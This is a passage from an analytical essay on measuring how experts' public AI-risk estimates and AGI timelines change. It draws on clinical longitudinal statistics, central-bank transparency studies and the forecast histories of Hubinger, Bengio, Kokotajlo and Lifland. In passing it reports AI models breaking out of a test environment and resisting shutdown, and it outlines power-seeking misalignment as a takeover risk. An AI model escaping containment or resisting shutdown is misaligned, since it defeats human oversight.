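where "history" might be the severity of the disease at the previous visit, and γ measures how strongly that severity brings patients back. The weight for a visit is then exp(−γ × history), so a visit by someone who was twice as likely to come in counts half as much. Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues, in *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* (2020), explain that this creates an artificial population in which the timing of visits no longer matters. They warn that bias returns if the model leaves out anything that affects both the visits and the disease.

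The method assumes that a patient's recorded history explains when they visit and that, given that history, their present condition has no further influence. Yiu and Su point out that no one can check this from the data, because the clinic measures the present condition only when the patient visits. The hundred people in the example violate the assumption. They all have the same recorded history, an estimate of 20%, and the speakers differ from the others by a change that nobody has recorded yet. A model based on history would give each of them a 16% chance of speaking, so the weights would all be equal and the average would still be a rise of five points.

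Yiu and Su add a term for the present condition, give it a range of plausible strengths, and find the point at which the conclusion fails. A similar check is possible with public statements. In the example, six speakers rose by 20 points and two fell by 20. The corrected average is above zero only if people who became more worried were less than three times as likely to speak as people who became less worried. A reader who doesn't know the true ratio may still be able to judge whether three is plausible.

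It would be risky to assume the ratio is always above one. *Intercept Estimation of Semi‐Parametric Joint Models in the Context of Longitudinal Data* notes that patients who feel unwell may visit the clinic more often, or less often because they are too ill to travel. Similarly, people who grow more worried about AI may start campaigning, or take a job at a company where they say less.

Counting statements can help before any modelling. Farzanfar, Abumuamar and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care*, recommend first looking at how many visits each patient made, how long the gaps were and what predicts them. They found that few published studies reported whether visit times might be informative. For AI risk, one could check whether people who give high estimates speak more often afterwards, or whether statements cluster around job changes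 and major news, as they did in September 2026.

### People who never speak again

Researchers often leave out patients who never return after a first appointment, since their data seem uninformative about change. Zhang, Heath and colleagues (2025) show in *Omitting patients with no follow-up leads to bias* that this biases the weights, because the analyst then estimates how often people visit using only those who came back. In a large trial of depression treatments, 481 of 4,041 patients had no follow-up assessment. Leaving them out made symptoms seem to improve faster and lowered the estimated total burden of symptoms over 16 weeks from 162 to 157 on the trial's scale.

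That is a small error, but the patients averaged more than three assessments each in those 16 weeks. In simulations, the bias grew as visits became rarer, and people state a p(doom) much less often than patients visit a clinic. A panel that kept only people with estimates from more than one year would drop ten of the 15 people in AI Impacts' table. In the hundred-person example, it would drop the 84 who stayed silent. The remaining 16 would appear to speak every time, so there would seem to be nothing to correct.

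The opposite mistake is to include the silent people and assume that they haven't changed their minds. A compiler who carried forward the old 20% estimate for all 84 of them would find an average rise of 0.8 points, which is close to the truth, but would find that only 8% of people had changed their minds, when 20% had. Public lists implicitly make the same assumption. Yoshua Bengio's 20% in the best-known list dates from July 2023, and its presence there in December 2026 is no evidence that he still holds it.

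Some people do report that their views haven't changed. In September 2026 the founder of 15.ai, a speech-synthesis website, responded to news of an AI proof in mathematics by posting that their p(doom) was below 1% and "hasn't changed much". But people seem to mention this mainly when something has happened that might have changed their minds, or when an interviewer asks.

Some people stop speaking publicly about AI risk for good. Someone who decides the danger was exaggerated may move to another field and stop posting about it, while those who remain alarmed keep writing. Someone who despairs may also leave. Medical statisticians treat dropping out of a study as a separate process from irregular visits. *Inverse‐Intensity‐Weighted Generalized Estimating Equations With Irregularly Measured Longitudinal Data and Informative Dropout* proposes a second set of weights for dropout, based on each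 patient's chance of leaving the study.

Forums don't usually record when someone leaves, so a compiler can't easily tell a person who has left from one who is between posts. The person's other writing can help. If they still write about AI every week but no longer mention extinction, the compiler knows they are still following the subject, but not why they stopped giving estimates. If they have stopped writing altogether, the compiler should end their series at the last statement.

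### Who gets asked, and who won't answer

Many estimates exist because an interviewer asked for them. When asked for the probability that she would personally die from AI before 2100, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said "like 20 percent or something" off the top of her head, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* from If Anyone Builds It. Without that question, she might not appear in any list of estimates. Jan Leike gave a range only after his interviewer offered 10 to 90%, and he agreed that he would probably say the same.

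A person's chance of adding to the record is therefore the chance that somebody asks them multiplied by the chance that they answer when asked. Interviewers have reasons to ask some people more than others. One podcast, Doom Debates, supplied at least four of the 39 estimates in the best-known list: 5%, 12%, 85% and 85%. It is a debate show, so its host has good reason to want guests with strong opinions, such as the subject of the episode "Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)". Interviewers also return to people whose views have become newsworthy, so the timing of a statement is informative even if the guest would have answered at any time.

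Other people are often asked for their p(doom) and decline to give one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain why in a note on the book's website. They consider a single probability defeatist because it hides how much depends on what society does. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. If most people mean the second and listeners hear the first, the numbers could discourage efforts that would prevent the catastrophe. They also complain that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures like baseball cards, when even 5% should be cause for extreme alarm. Yudkowsky has suggested asking people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

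Several estimates, each assuming a different response by society, would partly meet their objection. Gleave gave such estimates for different amounts of safety work, but few interviewers have time to ask for them. People with this objection are missing from the numerical record because they believe the outcome depends heavily on policy. Leaving them out would remove some of the most worried people in the field, and weighting the remaining people by profession or past statements would not replace them.

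A refusal is still more useful than silence because it shows that someone asked the question on a known date. The compiler can then separate people who had no opportunity to answer from people who declined. A refusal can also show that someone has become less willing to give a number. AI Impacts' collection includes an earlier estimate from Soares, and a panel that ended his series there would omit his later objection to the question.

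When someone hasn't given a number, other people may attribute one to them. The best-known list includes one for Yudkowsky. In a video on the book's website, Hinton attributes 99.999% to him, and a correction beneath the video describes that as "an insane degree of confidence". A coder could take the correction as evidence that Yudkowsky's estimate is below 99.999%, but that barely narrows the range.

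## Strategic presentation

Strategic presentation means shaping a stated estimate for its effect on an audience. Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to give a probability partly because of what they think it would do to listeners. Other people may choose the number they give for the same kind of reason.

Strategic presentation doesn't require lying. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is somewhere between 5% and 20%. She tells a senator 20% because she hopes for a new law, and a few months later tells a customer 5% because she hopes for a contract. She considers both numbers reasonable, but anyone comparing them would think her estimate had fallen by 15 percentage points. She could create a similar impression by giving honest estimates for two different events, a broadly defined one to the senator and a narrower one to the customer.

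Like strategic presentation, deference moves a public number away from a person's own view, but its purpose is accuracy. Someone who lowers their figure because well-informed colleagues are less worried would do the same in a private diary. Tact affects how people say something more than what they say. A doctor who says "I'm a bit worried about this scan" wants to spare the patient, and will give the odds if asked. In practice, the three are hard to tell apart. When Hinton defended his 10 to 20% as a way of showing that the risk is serious, he was describing strategic presentation, though hardly anyone would call it dishonest.

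A constant bias mostly cancels out in panel data, but a change in strategy between two statements can be mistaken for a change in belief. A person's strategy might change because they have taken a new job, acquired shares, or noticed that the subject is now respectable.

### Which way the incentives point

Strategic presentation is hard to correct for because speakers of the same kind don't always lean the same way. A company leader may want to sound either calm or alarmed to the same customers and regulators. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists the motives that cynics suggest for sounding alarmed. One is hype, since an AI that could kill everyone must be good enough for office work. Another is to distract from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is to frighten governments into letting only a few big companies build AI.

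Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic started the public argument of September 2026, claims that the bias is in the opposite direction. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, company leaders' published risk estimates are lower than what they believe.

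Campaigners benefit from urgency and time their statements accordingly. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement attacking Anthropic's "safety" branding on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. Such timing means that campaigners' statements will cluster around events that make the danger look large, though it is not evidence against the statement itself.

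Researchers can gain from sounding moderate about AI risk. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, a commenter worried that effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money, and who fund much AI safety work) had a record of "low-balling" AI risk in public. The commenter's example was 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that was publishing a range of 1 to 10% in 2017. That year the commenter had written, based on private correspondence, that more than 80% of specialists put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Another forum member doubted that the claim about specialists had been true in 2017 and offered a bet on whether it was true now. Outsiders can't read the correspondence, which is the relevant evidence.

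### The September 2026 episode

Coxon had spent three years researching AI model training, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that the two companies were gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt."

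Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. GDN Online reported that he also wrote that the risk from existing models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

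Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. He counts at least four similar earlier warnings since 2023, including a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support ways of deliberately slowing AI development. Shortly before the letter, two OpenAI models had reportedly broken out of a closed test environment. So most of the people who spoke in September had not recently changed their minds, and the reported breakout gave those who had grown more worried that summer a reason unrelated to anyone's shares.

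Commentators then disagreed about what Hubinger had been doing. Some called the post a blunder. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the post might complicate Anthropic's upcoming share offering, which Axios said could value the company at $2 trillion.

Others called it marketing for the same offering. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". She also said she would plead with investors not to put money into a company with such values. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) uses "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A technology that could end humanity also seems to deserve an enormous share of society's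 money.

A third group took the post at face value. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described it as the person responsible for the work reporting on its state "on the record and unprompted", although he was answering Coxon. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also seems to think the researchers mean what they say, and guesses that the companies keep building such systems because of an ideology of technological salvation.

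These readings conflict less than they seem to, since a sincere remark can be a blunder because of its consequences. Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, so on his account the warning could serve as a sales pitch without either man intending it as one. For a panel, what matters is whether Hubinger believed the number and would have given a similar one before there was anything to sell.

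### What Hubinger had said before

Three earlier statements bear on this.

| Date | Audience | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | a podcast, while he worked at MIRI | on the "pessimistic side" about humanity's prospects; no number |
| Early 2024 | a presentation | chances that three kinds of misalignment prove catastrophic: 5–10%, 10–15%, 20–25% |
| November 2025 | a forum post, adapted from an internal Anthropic document | the first now 1–5%; no new figures for the others |
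| September 2026 | X | more than 10% for human extinction within a decade; low risk from current models |

Hubinger's 2020 interview is the cleanest evidence, because he was then at MIRI, a non-profit that sells no AI. In Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, he said it seemed quite likely that the field would not be equipped to solve the hard problems by the time it needed to. In 2026, he said something close to this about Anthropic's lack of a plan.

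The later figures come from *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, in which Hubinger looked back at his 2024 presentation. The first kind of misalignment would come from pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. The second would come from later training that accidentally brings out a malign character. The third, which worried him most, would come from training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, where gathering resources and power helps the AI succeed.

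He didn't combine the three figures, but they put bounds on the chance that at least one of the problems occurs. If the problems overlap as much as possible, that chance equals the largest figure, 20 to 25%. If they are independent, it is 32% at the low end of his ranges (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80) and 43% at the high end. If no two can occur together, it is the sum of the figures, 35 to 50%. Cutting the first figure to 1–5% doesn't change the minimum, as long as he still held the third.

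By 2024 he gave at least a 20% chance to some catastrophic alignment problem, with no deadline. In 2026 he gave more than a 10% chance to extinction within ten years. The second event is narrower, and "more than" gives only a lower bound, so the two estimates don't show whether he became more worried. They are strong evidence against the idea that he invented an alarming number before a share offering. His one explicit revision, in November 2025, was downwards, and in the same post he called most current language models "pretty well aligned".

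Someone could still make a person's beliefs appear to change dramatically by comparing the wrong documents. Hubinger was an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. In a post eleven months later, he put the risk at more than 10%, but he was writing about future models, while the report assessed models that existed in the summer of 2025.

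Alexander makes a similar argument for the industry as a whole. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In the 2024 round of Grace's survey, more than half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics according to Alexander, gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that companies didn't invent the worry, but weaker evidence for any particular number. The survey question included disempowerment, and Hubinger's ten-year limit makes his claim considerably stronger. Old statements also don't show why a company tolerates or encourages new ones. Amodei could have been sincere since 2013 and still have timed his statements strategically.

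The episode may also have changed how other people present their views. Lichtenberg suggests that talk of extinction had become safe for politicians, and notes that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. If it became easier to state a high estimate in September 2026, many people's stated estimates could rise at once while their beliefs stayed the same. Someone compiling the estimates would see a shift across the whole panel, which normally looks like a response to evidence.

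Some beliefs would probably rise as well. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Someone caught up in one has really changed their mind, so asking them privately would confirm the change but wouldn't show that it was based on evidence.

### When people change jobs

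A new job can change a person's incentives on a known date. If their stated estimate changes around then, the new incentives may be the reason, but people also often change jobs because their beliefs have changed. It helps to check whether the estimate or the job changed first, and whether the new statement goes with or against the new incentive.

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to speak openly without being restricted by ties to a big company, as Nolan reports. On a strategic reading, he had been cautious because he was an employee, and his public statements became franker once he left. On a sincere reading, he had recently become more worried and left because of it.

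The order of events suggests that his stated timeline was sincere, because he had already told CBS in March, while still at Google, that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. The same comparison isn't possible for his p(doom), since he declined to give a figure in that interview. His freedom to speak shows more clearly in his comments about the industry. By 2025 he was accusing the big companies of lobbying for less regulation, which would be awkward for an employee to say.

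In 2026, the day after Coxon's post, Christiano announced that he was joining the board and safety committee of OpenAI, which he had left in 2021. Axios quotes him as expecting that humanity will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if anyone builds it without more robust alignment, and that most people could die as a result. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) adds that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

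A new director would normally have reason to sound reassuring, so an alarming statement on arrival is somewhat more credible. But someone who joins the board of a company he thinks dangerous also has to explain himself. He said he was joining to reduce the risks, and that explanation is more convincing the nearer and larger the danger is. The announcement may also help OpenAI, which can point to a worried expert among its directors.

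The change in Christiano's view is also less clear than it appears. Semafor contrasts the warning with his long-standing belief that AI would take off gradually, but the two are compatible because a takeoff that lasts years could still start soon. His first statement assumes superintelligence without better alignment, while his 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of AI takeover did not depend on that condition. The phrase "very near term" is the most likely sign of a real change, since it suggests a shorter timeline. His statements will be harder to interpret from now on because directors have duties of confidentiality, and what he says after leaving the board may be more informative than anything he says while on it.

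**Bengio becomes more optimistic, January 2026.** Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He attributed the change to research at LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025. LawZero is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would make honest predictions about the world but have no goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive anyone. He thought such a system could also check the behaviour of more dangerous ones.

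The article appeared on the day LawZero announced its board and advisory council. LawZero's backers include the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, which fund work on existential risk. Such funders have little reason to pay for a remedy if the danger is small or the remedy is hopeless. LawZero therefore benefits most from the message that the danger is grave and its approach can work, which is more or less what Bengio said.

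He would also say this if he believed it. People start organisations around ideas they think are promising, and someone who works on a problem full-time may well learn that it is more tractable than he feared. He gave a specific reason for changing his mind, and he volunteered that other researchers who worry about catastrophe don't generally share his confidence, which he had no need to mention to raise money.

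Bengio suggested a third possibility. Speaking of the companies, he said that psychologists call it "motivated cognition" when people keep out thoughts that threaten their idea of themselves, and that his own AI research had once been like that. The same could happen to him as the founder of a safety organisation. He would be sincere and give the same answer in private, but he would believe it partly because it comforted him. Only the later course of the research, or his reaction if it disappoints, would show this, since his private and public statements would match.

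Even taken at face value, the interview doesn't show how far his p(doom) fell, if at all. Suppose, for illustration, that he used to think 30%, and now thinks 5% if the leading companies adopt his method and 30% if they don't. His overall estimate would now be 10% if he thinks adoption is 80% likely, but 25% if he thinks it is 20% likely. He told Goldman that competitive pressure was pushing the companies the other way, and that a technical solution alone wouldn't be enough. A panel should record a self-reported move towards optimism in 2025, without a number.

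### Evidence from central bankers and economic forecasters

Nobody has systematically compared what people say about AI risk in private and in public. Economists have made a similar comparison for the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes and kept typed transcripts. Most members did not know the transcripts had been kept until October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve for more openness. The committee then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking in confidence with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

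Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, coded whether each member of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) voiced disagreement with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, had proposed. Members became less willing to disagree aloud once they knew that the public would eventually read their words. In *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005), Meade found that members voiced disagreement about 30% of the time in the transcripts of 1989 to 1997 but cast a dissenting vote only about 7.5% of the time, so someone with only the votes would have missed about three quarters of the disagreement.

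Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software that sorts text into topics to measure what each member talked about. Other events in 1993 could also have changed the meetings, so they compared newer members, who still had reputations to make, with longer-serving ones. After the change, the newer members covered more topics and cited more figures when discussing the economy. When discussing policy, they debated less and sounded more like Greenspan. Publicity had made them better prepared and more conformist. Judging by how much a member's topics influenced later discussion, the better preparation seemed to matter more than the conformity.

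Someone who expects to see their p(doom) in a headline may think harder about it, but may also stay closer to what their colleagues say. Private statements are therefore not necessarily a more accurate record of what people believe than public ones.

Named economic forecasters show a different pattern. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that forecasters whose firms gain most from publicity stray furthest from the consensus, since they benefit from being the only one who was right. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, studied forecasts that Business Week published under the forecasters' names, and found that older, more established forecasters made more extreme and less accurate predictions. Tom Stark of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve applied the same test in 1997 to a survey that identifies its participants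 only by number, and did not find the pattern. The two surveys had different participants, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that publishing forecasters' names contributed to the pattern.

Central bankers became more conformist in public, while some forecasters became less so, probably because they needed approval from different people. A junior committee member depends on colleagues, while an independent forecaster depends on being noticed. A young academic is probably more like the committee member, and a debate-show guest more like the forecaster. Nobody knows how large either effect is for p(doom), so we can't derive a correction factor from these results.

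### Checking a person's public number

Comparing what one person tells different audiences within a month is useful because beliefs rarely change much in that time. Hubinger's November 2025 post nearly allows this comparison. He wrote the original for colleagues at Anthropic about a month earlier, and he thanked nineteen people, including Marks, for discussing it or commenting. The original isn't public, so outsiders have to rely on its readers, who would probably have noticed if the public version gave a different account.

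The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that three weeks after Coxon's post, the company's prospectus warned investors about catastrophic risks and about models that resist shutdown. This is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't frightening the public while reassuring investors. But DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that securities law requires companies to disclose risks to buyers. A company that lists every conceivable risk to avoid lawsuits reveals little about how likely it thinks each one is, and a prospectus isn't any one person's opinion.

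Anonymous answers remove the incentive to impress, but a panel needs names. Researchers could tell a random half of survey respondents that their answers will be published under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. The difference between the two averages would estimate the effect of speaking publicly. Individual shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, but the estimate would still show whether public figures, on average, state higher or lower risks in public. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security already have a suitable group of respondents.

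Sacrifices are harder to fake than words. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in equity. These are strong reasons to believe that both men are sincere. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, so he has a financial stake in the industry, but it is hard to see how his post was a plan to enrich himself.

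A resignation doesn't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, however. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, and they differ on whether it is better to work on the problem from inside. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what pressure to race would do later. Coding resignations as high estimates and continued employment as low ones would put the two men at opposite ends of the scale, even though they roughly agree about the risk.

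A bet can reveal a person's probability for an event, but nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, so the person who expects doom has to be paid first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky could have invested the $100 at 2% a year above inflation, it would have grown to about $129 by then. If p is his probability of doom by 2030, he would break even when 200 × (1 − p) = 129, or when p is about 35%. Taken literally, the bet implies that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above a third. But $100 is a weak incentive, and Caplan reported that Yudkowsky was partly hoping that Caplan's unbroken record of winning bets would help humanity survive.

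## Trajectories checked by the people concerned

An outsider can check what someone said and when, but often has to guess what they meant and why they said something different before. The speaker may know both. In January 2026 the forecaster Eli Lifland published AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history of his own forecasts and those of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. Both men co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario released in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The history gives a quotation or a short explanation for nearly every entry, and is probably the fullest sourced record of how any individual's AI forecasts have changed.

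Each figure below is a median date for AGI, which the two men define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| November 2023 | 2027 | |
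| Early 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 | | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | slightly sooner | slightly sooner |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) |

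The last three rows come from later posts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, and the table subtracts that shift from the January dates. In August, the AI Futures Project said timelines had shortened slightly more. The November range comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and covers the authors as a group.

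Kokotajlo's median fell by about four decades in under five years, stayed at 2027 for two more years, rose by three and a half years during 2025, and has been falling since. Lifland's fell more slowly and began to rise at about the same time. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gives Lifland's median as around 2031. This matches his April 2025 entry and gives it some outside support.

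### Where the series changes its question

Kokotajlo's 2070 median comes from a single forecast. In 2018 he gave the forecasting site Metaculus a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, which Lifland thinks "maybe means something like 2070 median". If the chance were the same every year, the median would be about 2061. Someone who expected AGI either by 2040 or probably never would have no median. The figure for early 2020 comes from the same question. By then he had moved to 40%, which gives a median of 2047 if the yearly chance is constant. His median therefore moved by 20 years on Lifland's reading and 14 on the constant-chance calculation. A panel should record the change he actually made, from 30% to 40% by 2040.

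The largest jump in the table, from 2050 to 2030 within a year, coincides with a change in the event being forecast. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, defines this as the point after which human decisions can no longer change how things play out, and lists it separately from the arrival of any particular capability. It could come before or after AGI. Kokotajlo's AGI median probably did fall, because the next entry, for August 2021, is an AGI median of 2029. But the date is uncertain by many months, and Lifland gives no reason for the fall, so a compiler who attributed it to OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in mid-2020 would be guessing.

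The 2029 entries have a different weakness, since both are recollections. The quotation behind the August 2021 figure begins "When I wrote this story", and the one behind the early 2022 figure refers to the time when Kokotajlo joined OpenAI. The remark quoted for December 2022 mentions only that his timelines had shortened somewhat. The support for 2027 is a February 2025 comment that his median had been there "since 2022". The date he joined OpenAI is also unclear, since Kokotajlo places it early in 2022 and Lifland's entry lists it as late that year.

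Kokotajlo's 2027 figure from November 2023 was his median for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and his 2028 figure from April 2025 was for an "intelligence explosion". Both are close to what he means by AGI, and in early 2024 he gave 2027 for AGI itself, so combining them with his AGI forecasts distorts the trajectory little. Lifland plots a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so the change from "around 2030" in November 2025 to "December 2030" in January 2026 looks like half a year's delay, though both could easily express the same belief.

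Lifland was stricter with his own early years. He left AGI blank for 2020 because he wasn't sure what he had thought. He had given Metaculus a median of 2041 that year, but for "weakly general AI", an easier target. Using that figure would have made his forecast appear to shift 19 years later by 2021, when it probably wasn't getting later at all. His 2021 figure of 2060 comes from Holden Karnofsky, who gave about 50% by 2060 for "transformative AI". Lifland recalled that his own views had been roughly the same. He was also discounting what he heard, because he thought people who go into AI safety tend to be those who expect AI soon.

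He can't say for certain why he made two of the changes. He writes "I forget exactly why" of the step to 2038, though he guesses that GPT-4 contributed. He writes "I forget why" of the step to 2035, though he suspects the cause was the time he was spending around people with shorter timelines. These two steps account for 15 of the 29 years by which his median fell between 2021 and April 2025. So the best-documented series available has good evidence for the size of these changes but poor evidence for their causes, even though he looked for the causes himself.

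Nor are the two series independent. The gap between them was 11 years in early 2024 and three years by April 2025. Lifland had moved earlier, partly through company, while Kokotajlo had moved later and named as his main reason an argument that Lifland and another colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing. (He added that he probably found it convincing because of other events, such as a slowdown in the gains from training larger models.)

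A further problem came to light only in August 2026, when the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the authors had been assuming the opposite. All forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Dropping an allowance for slowdowns can only bring a forecast date forward, so some of August's slight shortening may come from the new assumption and not from a change in belief. The project also edited the supplementary materials to match, so they now include a condition that was not there when the earlier forecasts came out.

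### How two and a half years became seven

In early January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a Guardian article republished by the Irish Examiner, reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that he had pushed his forecast for autonomous coding back from 2027 to the early 2030s, and his forecast for superintelligence back to 2034.

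Lifland's history was a response to this coverage. He found two main errors. First, reporters had compared an old most-likely year with a new figure of a different kind. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. His median was already 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* stated at the launch. The two differ whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, if someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 49% later or never, the mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, the year the cumulative probability first passes 50%. A reporter who compared last year's mode with this year's median would report a two-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

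Second, reporters attributed dates based on Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo. The dates came from a forecasting model that the group had just released with a public website, which displayed results for Lifland's parameters by default. They also differed somewhat from Lifland's own views. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that its authors' views rest only partly on the model. In January, Lifland's median for full coding automation was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for AGI was a year and a half earlier.

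Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. The version in circulation has it moving from 2027 to 2034, a delay of seven years. About one year of the difference comes from starting at 2027, which was his mode rather than his median, and about three and a half come from ending at 2034. Some of those three and a half years may reflect a change of milestone, since TechCentral.ie attaches 2034 to superintelligence. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) describes both years as Kokotajlo's medians for AGI, so a change of milestone does not explain its error. It appeared in October, nine months after the correction and after two updates in which he had moved his forecast earlier.

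The newspapers did get the direction right, and Lifland concedes that his group had not displayed its old medians very prominently. "Most likely" is also a complicated idea. In the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026), Lifland recalled that the scenario's 2027 dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. One of the scenario's authors wrote in the discussion under *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025* that the scenario was faster than the team's medians but close to most of their modes. A reader objected that the team seemed to build a mode by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, which gives too early a date. The objection is correct when steps can overrun by more than they can fall short. If three successive steps each have a most likely length of six months and a tail of longer possibilities (a gamma distribution with shape 2), adding the most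 likely lengths gives 18 months, but the most likely total is 30.

The uncertainty around these medians is also much larger than the shifts that made the news. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives forecasts from one of Lifland's models of when superhuman coding will arrive. In April 2025 the median was 2027, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2039. After corrections in May, the median was 2029, with a range from 2026 to 2052.

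### Carlsmith says "oops"

Joseph Carlsmith has provided a similar record for p(doom). In a 2023 essay, he explained why he had raised his 2021 estimate of 5% to more than 10%.

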